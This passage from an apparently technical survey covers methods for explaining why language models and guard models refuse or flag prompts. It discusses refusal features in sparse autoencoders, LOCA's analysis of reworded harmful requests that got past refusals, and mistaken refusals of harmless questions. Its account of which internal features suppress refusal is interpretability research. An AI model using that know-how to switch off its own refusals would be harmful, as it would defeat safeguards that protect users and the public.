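The verb feature is the most active, but the refusal does not depend on it. The legal feature is the most closely aligned with the refusal direction, but it is inactive on this prompt, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The violence feature is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, but it has the largest effect on the refusal because later layers add the refusal direction when it is active.

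Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use cosine similarity only to shortlist features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In every layer, they take the 10 features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction, then estimate how much patching each one would change the first word of the reply. They average the estimates over the prompt's tokens and keep the 20 features with the largest effects.

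The estimates come from integrated gradients with 10 points, because patching every feature separately would take too many runs. Patching normally needs a second prompt of similar length. Yeo and colleagues avoid this by taking the second set of activations from the same prompt with the refusal direction erased. Their scores therefore measure how much each feature contributes to the effect of erasing that direction, not to the effect of changing a word.

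The method always keeps 20 features, so the ones it drops haven't failed a causal test. It drops 240 of the 260 candidates from Gemma's 26 layers, and the 21st feature may have almost as large an effect as the 20th.

To test the selected features, Yeo and colleagues multiplied their activations by −3 in Gemma and −1 in Llama, then counted how often the models answered harmful requests. The combined method found features that controlled refusal in both models. Choosing features by cosine alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. That failure may not show that the causal step is needed, because the cosine-only version also differed in picking its features from all layers at once. Yeo and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on the layers nearest the refusal direction. A fairer comparison would take the same number of features from every layer. Choosing by estimated effect alone also did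 poorly. On Gemma it favoured features for "creativity" or "programming syntax", which can change the first word of a reply without having much to do with refusal.

Multiplying a feature's activation by a negative number is also a stronger intervention than removing the feature. Activations are normally zero or positive, so multiplying a positive one by −3 puts the model in a state it doesn't reach by itself. The test shows that these features can control refusal, but not how much they contributed to any particular refusal.

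### From harm to refusal

Yeo and colleagues then repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They took the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, to be refusal features and treated the rest as harm features. The average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.23 for the refusal features and 0.19 for the harm features, so cosine similarity hardly distinguishes the two groups.

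Reversing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while reversing 100 times as many random features lowered it by 5% and 19%. Reversing the harm features also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as most refusals do, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. These results support the idea that a word activates a harm feature, which in turn activates refusal features.

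The refusal features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, so someone who looked only for the token with the highest activation would blame the formatting. Deleting those tokens did reduce refusals, but Yeo and colleagues attributed this to the unfamiliar format. Deleting a verb can similarly change a score by breaking the grammar.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, had searched for the start of this route in Gemma-2-2B. They measured how far the vector at the last prompt token in layer 15 extends along the refusal direction, and took the gradient of that length with respect to the vectors $h_i$ in layer 5. The score of feature $j$ is

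$$s_j=\sum_i v_j\cdot\frac{\partial(\hat r\cdot h_{\text{last}})}{\partial h_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens of the prompt. A high score means that adding a little of the feature in layer 5 would strengthen the refusal direction ten layers later.

They tried this on three harmless requests they had written to be close to the border of refusal: one about hugging, one about a laboratory experiment and one about getting paid by a client. The model answered all three. For hugging, the top feature concerned sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse, saying it doesn't produce sexually explicit material. Adding a feature for infectious disease made it refuse the laboratory request, and adding one for scams made it refuse the payment request. The features with the most negative scores for hugging included ones for social gestures and farewells.

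The model's change from answering to refusing is better evidence of the route than the reason given in its output. A commenter on the post argues that a model's refusal may be determined before it generates the justification.

Three hand-written prompts are very few, and Lee, Breck and Arditi acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also suspect that the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may have levelled off there and left little gradient. Summing over tokens hides which word a feature acts through. The score $s_j$ also doesn't include the feature's activation, so a feature that would make the model refuse can score highly even when it is absent from the prompt and can't explain the flag.

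### LOCA: which changes restore a refusal

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) study pairs of prompts in which the model refused a harmful request but answered a reworded version of it. For each pair, their method, LOCA, looks for a small set of changes to the model's internal state that makes it refuse the reworded version too.

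The two versions usually differ in length, so LOCA first matches their tokens. It repeats or skips tokens of the original request until the original has as many as the reworded one, then pairs them in order. The template tokens after the request are the same in both versions, so LOCA pairs them directly.

LOCA then scores every combination of a token position $i$ and a feature direction $v$:

$$d(i,v)=\Bigl[\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p)\cdot v\Bigr]\Bigl[\bigl(h^{o}_{m(i)}-h_i\bigr)\cdot v\Bigr].$$

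$p_o$ and $p$ are the probabilities of the first reply token for the original and reworded requests, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The vector $h_i$ is from the reworded request, and $h^{o}_{m(i)}$ is from the matching token of the original. The first bracket is how fast the divergence changes as $h_i$ moves along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move $h_i$ in that direction. A slope of −0.5 over a distance of 2 gives a predicted fall of 1.0, while a steeper slope of −2 over a distance of 0.1 gives only 0.2.

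LOCA makes the patch with the largest predicted fall, then reruns the model and recomputes all the scores before choosing the next patch. Recomputing matters when two features carry the same information. Each may have a predicted effect of 1.0 at first, but after LOCA patches one, patching the other may add only 0.1. A method that picks all its patches at the start would choose both.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with between 140 and 334 pairs per model. On average, it restored refusal after about six patches on Llama, about 10 on Qwen and about 12 on Gemma-2. The methods of Yeo and colleagues and of Lee, Breck and Arditi, adapted to the same task, often failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. Neither was designed to work with so few patches, since both originally changed a feature at every token. But LOCA also did worse when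 Kumar and Ahuja removed either its token-by-token gradients or its recomputation, so both seem to help.

These results depend on the first word of the reply. In about 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the refusal and the answer began with the same word, so LOCA had almost nothing to correct. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja generated full replies for 50 Llama pairs after 20 patches, and LOCA still restored more refusals than the other two methods.

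The tokens that LOCA chose depended on the layer. In Llama's layer 3, it mostly patched tokens of the user's request, with no preference between words and punctuation. By layer 15 it favoured template tokens, and almost everything it chose was punctuation. The shift to punctuation is partly due to the shift to template tokens, because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation. Still, a token-level explanation has to name the layer, since a full stop in layer 15 may hold information from a word several positions earlier. The early layers are the most useful for tracing words, but the formula is least accurate there. Across 28,000 patches, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured changes, and the largest errors were in layer 3.

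For one request about obtaining weapons illegally, two patches in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One patch, at a template token, strengthened a feature for harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark, weakened a feature for requests to write code. This suggests that the rewording had made a harmful request look like a programming task. In layer 3, refusal took five patches, and the last *strengthened* a feature that is most active after harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted that feature. Its label may also be a poor guide because LOCA patches the length of $h_i$ along $v$, which can be above zero even when the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of zero.

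More troublingly, LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two requests at random. They suggest that most tokens of the original request carry a similar safety signal by the layers in question, so a patch can use any of them. If so, a patch at a particular word doesn't show that rewording that word got the request through. The word may only be a convenient place to add a signal that was present throughout the original.

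### Enough to change the outcome

A successful patch shows that a change is enough to alter the output, but not that the model normally produces the output that way. Suppose a model refuses whenever either a violence feature or a legal-warning feature is strong. It refuses a request that activates both, but answers a reworded version that activates neither. Restoring the violence feature brings back the refusal, and LOCA would stop there. But the rewording worked only because it weakened both features, so an explanation that mentions violence alone is incomplete.

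Patching in the other direction can miss the cause altogether, because weakening the violence feature in the refused request leaves the legal feature strong. Leave-one-out misses the cause in the same way when a prompt contains two violent synonyms. In real models, parts that are normally inactive can also take over when an analyst disables another part. Testing both directions, and pairs of features as well as single ones, reduces these errors. LOCA picks the best patch at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of patches.

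### Patches that open a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a less obvious problem with patching along a single direction. Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, stores $(x,0,x)$ in three hidden units, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always $x$ and comes through the third unit. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because its value stays at 0.

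Patching the run with $x=1$ from the run with $x=5$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores the third unit, changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, as one would expect if this direction carried $x$, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the runs from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and passed it to the second, a dormant unit that the network does not use in normal runs.

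The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to say which of two people received something. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside one layer to carry the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero cut that reduction to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

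Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal check also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, patching along the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Patching with only the part of this direction that affects the output, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, gives 1.8, so even the third unit would count as an illusion under the check.

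This counterexample depends on leaving the remaining vector short. If the vector is stretched to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in practice, a short calculation shows that the output is 5 and the third unit passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that stretching would make the mismatch larger. The illusory direction also passes after stretching, because the network's output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. This small network therefore can't show whether the check works.

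Wu and colleagues make two stronger arguments in their reply. The first is that a direction the model uses may well have a part that later layers ignore, since nothing in training prevents this. The second is that the patch in GPT-2 changed which name the model predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the model's preference is large for one layer among several that contribute. Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether it reveals something about how the network works or creates a route that the network doesn't otherwise use.

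A route that exists only under patching can't explain a flag, because the administrator's question went through the model unpatched. The refusal studies patch or steer the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider this less prone to the problem, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through the residual stream. An illusion is therefore less likely, but still possible for a particular feature. An analyst can check by patching the whole vector at the same position and layer. If patching a single feature restores the refusal but patching the whole vector doesn't, the feature's effect may come from a combination of values that neither prompt produces.

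## How attribution scores are tested and what the tests found

Patching the whole vector checks one explanation of one flag. To choose between attribution methods, an analyst has to know how often each one is right, but for most prompts nobody knows which words the guard relied on. Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly, though a bad method can pass any of these tests. They remove the high-scoring words and measure how the output changes, compare the scores with words that people picked out, or add words to the prompt that they already know will cause the flag.

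### Removing words in order of their scores

A deletion curve starts from the full prompt and removes the highest-scoring token, then the next highest as well, until nothing is left. If $x_{\setminus k}$ is the prompt without its top $k$ tokens, the result is the average height of the curve:

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}F(x_{\setminus k}).$$

For a deletion curve, a low value is good because it means the target score fell early. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, so a high value is good.

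The invented guard that multiplies a violence total by a people total gives "kill a person" a score of 0.99. Removing "person", then "kill", then "a" leaves scores of 0.09, 0 and 0, which average 0.03. Removing "kill" first gives an average of 0.05. A method that ranked "a" first and "person" second would average 0.36, so the test easily detects that mistake.

The test is less reliable when removing part of the prompt damages the text. If a guard rates broken sentences as safe, a method can score well by ranking verbs first, even if the verbs didn't cause the flag. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that unnatural altered text can also make a model refuse. The refusal score may then stay high after the responsible word is removed, so a correct attribution fails the test. Walker and Ewetz replace the sentences they remove with end-of-sequence tokens, which keeps the length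 constant but does little to make the prompt more natural.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use one set of high-scoring words, $R$, instead of a whole curve:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F(x)-F(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=F(x)-F(R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the target score when $R$ is removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when only $R$ remains, and should be low. Some papers reverse which direction is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the original output remains in each case, so under its definitions a good method has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. In its tests on biographies, removing $R$ had a limited effect with every method, because the model could write plausible text from what it had learned in training.

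The two measures can give opposite results for the same word. If a flag needs both "kill" and "person", "kill" alone passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test. If either of two violent synonyms is enough to cause the flag, one of them alone passes sufficiency but fails comprehensiveness. In both cases, a set with both words passes both tests. So does a set containing the entire prompt, so a fair comparison has to fix the size of $R$.

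### The soft tests and how much text they keep

Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed soft versions of these measures that need no cut-off. With scores between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score $s_i$ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test *removes* each token with probability $s_i$. Let $H(x')$ be the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the altered prompt $x'$ shifts the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and let $H_0$ be that distance when every embedding is zero. Then

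$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\,H_0-H(x'_{\text{keep}})\bigr)}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H(x'_{\text{remove}})}{H_0},$$

and high values are good for both.

Suppose a method gives every word a score of 0.9. The first test keeps about 90% of the prompt, so the output barely changes. The second removes about 90%, so the output changes a lot. The method does well on both tests without distinguishing between words.

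In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed that this happens in practice. They applied the original tests to a Llama model on IMDb film reviews, with random scores as a control. On Soft-NS, random scores came second of eight with 0.132, just behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, with 0.138, and well ahead of integrated gradients with 0.089. Random scores kept an average of 80 words per review, Grad-ELLM kept 62, and integrated gradients kept 18. Value zeroing, which blanks out each token's representation and measures the change in the output, kept only 8 and came last.

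Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

With scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and a target of 0.5, $\alpha$ is about 1.88 and the new scores are 0.82 and 0.18. The ranking of the words stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected number of words. A method that gives every word 0.9 ends up with 0.5 for every word, which is the same as keeping a random half. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

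The correction changed the rankings a lot. For both the Llama and Mistral models, value zeroing and raw attention had the two lowest sufficiency scores on IMDb before the correction and the two highest after it. Random scores fell to last place on average sufficiency over five datasets. No method clearly led on that average, but Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models.

On corrected comprehensiveness, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Even on sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the task needs a lot of context or because the methods put their top words in the wrong order. The second possibility would be a serious problem for someone who wants to know which three words caused a flag.

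The case for Grad-ELLM's place in the ranking is weaker than the case for the correction. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines that scored best on this test, while most competing methods ran with default settings. They also limited ReAGent to 32 replacement steps to save computation, which may have lowered its results. The corrected tests still set embeddings to zero, which produces inputs that no user could type.

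### A comparison on three tasks

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used hard removal to compare nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's own method, LTP, starts from the direction that raises the target token's logit and carries it backwards through the network, treating each layer as approximately linear. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction that reaches the input.

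Disruption is the probability of the correct next token after the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens are set to zero, and lower is better. Recovery is the same probability when all the other embeddings are set to zero instead, and higher is better. The table gives recovery minus disruption, averaged over different numbers of tokens, for completing factual statements, answering questions about a paragraph, and judging film reviews.

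| Method | Facts | Questions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP had the best total on every task, but it didn't always find the words whose removal did the most damage. Last-layer attention scored slightly better on disruption for the factual statements (5.26 against 5.79), as did average attention for the questions (17.06 against 17.73). LTP still had the best totals on these tasks because its recovery scores were better. On the film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, LTP led on both measures.

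Random scores should total about zero if the test covers every number of tokens evenly, because removing a random third of the words is the same as keeping a random two-thirds. Their total is close to zero on two tasks but reaches 8.56 on the factual statements, so a gap of a few points on that task means little. Input times gradient did no better than random on the factual statements and hardly better on the reviews. But it was clearly better than random in Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test, which also used IMDb reviews and the same Llama model. An analyst could therefore keep or discard this method depending on which test they read.

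The comparison omits leave-one-out, which would have shown how much accuracy the faster methods lose. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with exact activation patching, but for the model's attention heads rather than for words. Over 1,024 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. A long prompt probably also has many words with almost no effect, so rank correlation over all its words would understate an attribution's accuracy.

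### Planting the answer in the prompt

Researchers can plant the evidence in a prompt so that they don't have to infer which words mattered. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to an invented place in a long stretch of unrelated essays. The prompt ended with a question asking for the password. Once the model had answered correctly, they scored every input token for its importance to "Yin" and computed the hit ratio, the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the planted sentence and the final question.

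Zhang and colleagues found that every existing method they tested gave most of its total score to irrelevant text. The share grew with the length of the prompt and was over 90% at 10,000 tokens. In a heat map for one of the better methods, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". They conclude that these methods fail to distinguish tokens that dominate the attention pattern from tokens that contribute to the output.

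They propose attention bias optimisation, or ABO. It adds an adjustable number $a_i$ to the attention that the model gives token $i$, before the softmax, and searches for the values that minimise

$$-\log p(y\mid x,a)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(a_i),$$

where $y$ is the target token and the second term penalises raising attention to many tokens at once. The $a_i$ are the attribution scores. They call these causal by construction, and ABO does intervene in the model. But a high score means that *more* attention to a word would make the output likelier, which differs from the effect of taking the word away. A word that already gets nearly all the attention might need no increase.

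The hit ratio falls with length partly because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. Suppose a method gives each relevant token 20 times the score of each irrelevant one. If 75 tokens are relevant, the hit ratio is 62% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 28% in a prompt of 4,000, although the method distinguishes relevant from irrelevant tokens equally well in both. Dividing the average score of a relevant token by that of an irrelevant one removes this effect. The published hit ratios for a Llama 2 model give the following values.

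| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO | 41.75% | 18.83% | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| AT2 (learns from attention weights) | 21.15% | 6.62% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73% | 5.24% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Input times gradient | 12.20% | 1.68% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49% | 2.28% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Equal scores | 7.50% | 1.88% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

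The two gradient methods do get worse, and at 4,000 tokens they are close to useless. The top three methods distinguish relevant tokens slightly better in the longer prompt. ABO still leads after the adjustment.

The hit ratio counts the final question as relevant, so a method that gave its entire score to the last line of every prompt would get 100% without finding the planted sentence. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the essays, being about something else, have no effect on the answer. But removing thousands of irrelevant words might well make the password easier to retrieve, which would mean those words had a negative effect.

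The test closest to a safety problem used 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The highest-scoring words were replaced with spaces, and a Mistral model continued the text. Average toxicity fell from 0.53 to 0.24 when the words were chosen by ABO scores, to 0.28 with AT2 and to 0.41 with TokenSHAP. The published comparison doesn't include removing random words or removing every word on a list of insults, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall required attribution.

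### Words that people would choose

Agreement with annotated words is the cheapest test, because it needs no further runs of the model. *TRACE* uses it to grade the evidence that guard models cite for their own verdicts. If $A$ is the collection of tokens the guard cites and $B$ the reference, the score for one example is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

A guard that cites five tokens, including all three in the reference, scores 0.75. This score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a list of alarming words could score well without any access to the guard.

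*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) applied this kind of test to mistaken refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it unusually relevant to flags. It compared the tokens each method highlighted with the words annotators had marked as sensitive. SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and feature ablation 0.71. Feature ablation scored lowest even though it is the only one of the three that simply removes a token and measures the effect. This could be because removing tokens damaged the prompt's grammar. The model may also have sometimes refused for a reason the annotators hadn't thought of, in which case feature ablation highlighted the right tokens but was scored as wrong.

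Hate-speech data make it possible to compare the two properties. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, trained three language models to classify posts from HateXplain, a collection of hateful and ordinary posts. Their method, DMDIntel, finds the main patterns in how a model's internal vectors change from one token to the next, then ranks tokens by how far they shift the vector along those patterns. They compared it with integrated gradients and with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the directions in which the vectors vary most.

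Plausibility was the share of reference words among each method's top ten. Faithfulness was the fall in the classifier's accuracy when the top words were replaced with spaces.

| Model | Method | Reference words found | Fall in accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 50.66% |
| | PCA | 0.60 | 56.88% |
| | DMDIntel | 0.64 | 45.50% |
| Qwen3, 4B | Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 57.01% |
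| | PCA | 0.60 | 47.75% |
| | DMDIntel | 0.64 | 44.31% |
| Mistral, 7B | Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 34.79% |
| | PCA | 0.67 | 51.19% |
| | DMDIntel | 0.65 | 44.53% |

Joshi and colleagues report that integrated gradients concentrate on a few explicit toxic words and miss the contextual ones. But on Llama and Qwen, masking the words selected by integrated gradients reduced the classifier's performance more than masking those selected by DMDIntel. If those two classifiers detect hate mostly from explicit words, an explanation that leaves out the context describes them correctly. On Mistral, integrated gradients did worse by both measures, so they probably did miss words that mattered. Joshi and colleagues also write that their method always ranks first or second in the masking test, but it came last of the three methods on Llama and Qwen.

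The reference words came from GPT-4.1's ranking of the most important words. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, its rankings for hateful posts had an overlap of 0.54 with those of two human annotators, whose rankings had an overlap of 0.62 with each other. A gap of 0.04 between methods is small compared with that disagreement.

Another way to make explanations both plausible and faithful is to change the classifier. *ToxiTrace* (2026) trains a detector of toxic Chinese text so that its gradients point to the toxic phrases. Masking the phrases each detector's gradients pointed to lowered the toxicity score more for this detector than for an ordinarily trained one. Because the test compares two different detectors, the training may have done more than make the explanation more accurate. It may also have made the detector depend more on the toxic phrases, which may be better for a developer.

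### Judging removal by removal

Most of these tests remove words, and so do many of the methods they judge. A measure called infidelity makes the circularity easy to see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-(F(x)-F(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input and $\phi$ the list of attribution scores. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in the target score that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs.

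If every $I$ removes one word, leave-one-out has an infidelity of exactly zero, because its scores are the changes in output caused by those removals. If $I$ removes "kill" and "person" together from "kill a person", leave-one-out predicts a fall of 1.73, but the real fall is 0.99, which integrated gradients predict exactly. For any fixed set of changes to the prompt, a least-squares formula gives the scores with the lowest possible infidelity, so the choice of changes largely determines which method does best. Huang and Chan likewise note that value zeroing should in theory be the best possible method in a deletion test that measures changes in probability.

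One reply is that this is acceptable if the test makes the change people care about. Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition of faithfulness, which is always relative to a stated family of interventions. An attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. For masking, validity means that the model saw masked text during training. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail the first condition and that ordinary removal methods fail the second.

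The administrator wants to know what would happen if the question used a different word, so a test that replaces words suits that purpose. The circularity is a problem when a method and its test share the same fault. For example, a method that overrates verbs because deleting them breaks the grammar will score well in a test that also deletes them. Scoring with one kind of change and testing with another, such as masking for the scores and plausible replacements for the test, would expose the fault. *From Plausible to Actionable* is more pessimistic, because synthetic replacements can introduce artefacts of their own.

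### Scores that ignored the model, or misled about it

Researchers had doubts about attribution before it was used on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, barely changed and mostly traced the edges in the picture.

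Later work narrowed the conclusion. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the check's outcome depends partly on the task, because some tasks leave little room for the maps to differ. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that randomising from the top down leaves much of the activity in the lower layers intact, so the check is a poor way to rank methods that pass it. It still gives good reason to reject a method whose scores don't depend on the weights.

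*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a developer could deliberately hide a classifier's bias from two methods that explain a prediction by altering the input many times. The classifier discriminated by race on real records but followed a harmless rule whenever a record looked artificially altered. The explanations then tended to name the harmless features. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) responded by generating more realistic alterations, which are harder for such a classifier to detect.

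*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models Is Manipulable*, by Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, combined a text classifier with a second network that hardly affected the predictions but dominated the gradients. This could make the explanation point to stop words, for example. In the same year, Anders and colleagues traced a similar manipulation of other classifiers to directions in which real data never vary. They made such manipulation harder by discarding the part of the gradient along those directions.

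Both attacks require control over the model, so they matter most when a vendor has a reason to hide how its guard works. The effect of the first can also arise by accident, because a guard trained without broken sentences may apply a different rule to them.

### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the input's target score and the baseline's. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. If the model comes from a class flexible enough to represent functions of almost any shape, as neural networks can, an analyst who has only the attribution scores can, in the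 worst case, do no better than guess how the model behaves on inputs near the one explained.

Suppose a guard scores the one-word prompt "kill" at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.1. Any complete attribution method must then give "kill" the difference, 0.8. That attribution is the same whether the guard would score "stop" at 0.05 or 0.95, so it can't show whether replacing "kill" with "stop" would remove the flag.

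Despite the theorem, the 0.8 correctly measures how "kill" compares with the baseline. The theorem covers the worst case, so scores may still be informative for guards that people actually train, and extra knowledge about the guard can make them so. For example, if a guard is known to add up its token vectors, the scores determine the effect of every removal. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients or leave-one-out, because they aren't complete, but they may not do better. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that running the model repeatedly can answer a specific question directly, which here takes one run with "stop".

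### Similarity attribution has hardly been tested

None of these comparisons includes a method that scores words by their closeness to a list of unsafe terms. *Beyond Over-Refusal* explains refusals, but it uses SHAP, integrated gradients and feature ablation. The most similar methods are PCA and DMDIntel, which score a word by its movement along certain directions without using the classifier's output. PCA's words had the largest effect on two of the three HateXplain models, so a method that doesn't use the output can sometimes find words that matter. But PCA's directions came from the classifier's own vectors for the post, not from a list of terms.

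*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides some evidence about whole prompts. It used GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts and called the remaining wording refusal triggers. Harmless prompts that a model refused were closer to these triggers in its internal states than harmless prompts it answered. A list of unsafe terms would leave out these triggers because their wording looks innocent. The finding doesn't identify which word in a refused prompt caused the refusal.

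*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) sets a suitable standard for conversations where a model complied with an unsafe request. Removing the highly scored evidence should weaken the unsafe behaviour, and the scores should not depend mainly on individual alarming words. Similarity attribution would have difficulty meeting the second requirement because it is designed to find alarming words.

Embedding similarity would probably do well on some of the other tests and poorly on others. It should agree well with annotators, who also look for alarming words. If it scored words by closeness to the answer, it would easily find the planted password, since "Yin" appears in the planted sentence. If it used embeddings from another model, it would fail the weight-randomisation check completely, because randomising the guard's weights would not change the similarity scores. Deletion tests on a real guard would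 be the most informative, especially on prompts where the word whose replacement removes the flag is not the word closest to the unsafe concept.

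## Explaining one flag from start to finish

A guard model gives the administrator's question, "How do I kill the Python process on my server?", an unsafe score of 0.62, which is above the 0.50 threshold, so the filter blocks it. (All scores in this example are invented.) "Kill" has by far the highest cosine similarity to "violence", so similarity attribution would attribute the flag to that word alone. Rerunning the guard on edited versions of the question explains the flag more fully.

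### Finding the component and repeating the flag

Before editing anything, the analyst needs to confirm that the guard raised the flag, not the model behind it. An operator can check the logs, but a user of a hosted service may have to guess. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models. They found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models had the same safety-policy reason code. They suspect that these refusals come from the provider's serving system rather than the model itself, but a code that broad would fit either source.

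The better evidence comes from changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. On 36 of the prompts, this changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of three other models by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A separate classifier that never reads the system prompt could explain the Anthropic models' stability, but so could very consistent training.

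The large swings in the other models show why the analyst should reproduce a flag with the original system prompt and conversation in place. Even then, the flag may not recur. For each benchmark prompt that a model refused, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports four more tries. In 399 of about 4,500 such cases, the model refused on some of the new tries but not others. For those prompts, comparing one run before an edit with one run after it would prove very little.

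The administrator's flag does recur, and it comes from the guard, so the target score is the guard's unsafe score.

### Editing the question

Embedding similarity puts "kill" on the shortlist. A gradient from the guard might add "process", which no list of violent terms would include. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) makes a shortlist another way, by building a refusal direction from matched pairs of harmful and neutral words and using it to score words across the vocabulary. This list reflects the model's own behaviour, but it gives "kill" the same score in every question.

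The analyst then replaces each shortlisted expression with one that keeps the request the same, and changes an irrelevant word as a control.

| Edit | Score | Change | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | | Yes |
| "my" → "our" | 0.60 | −0.02 | Yes |
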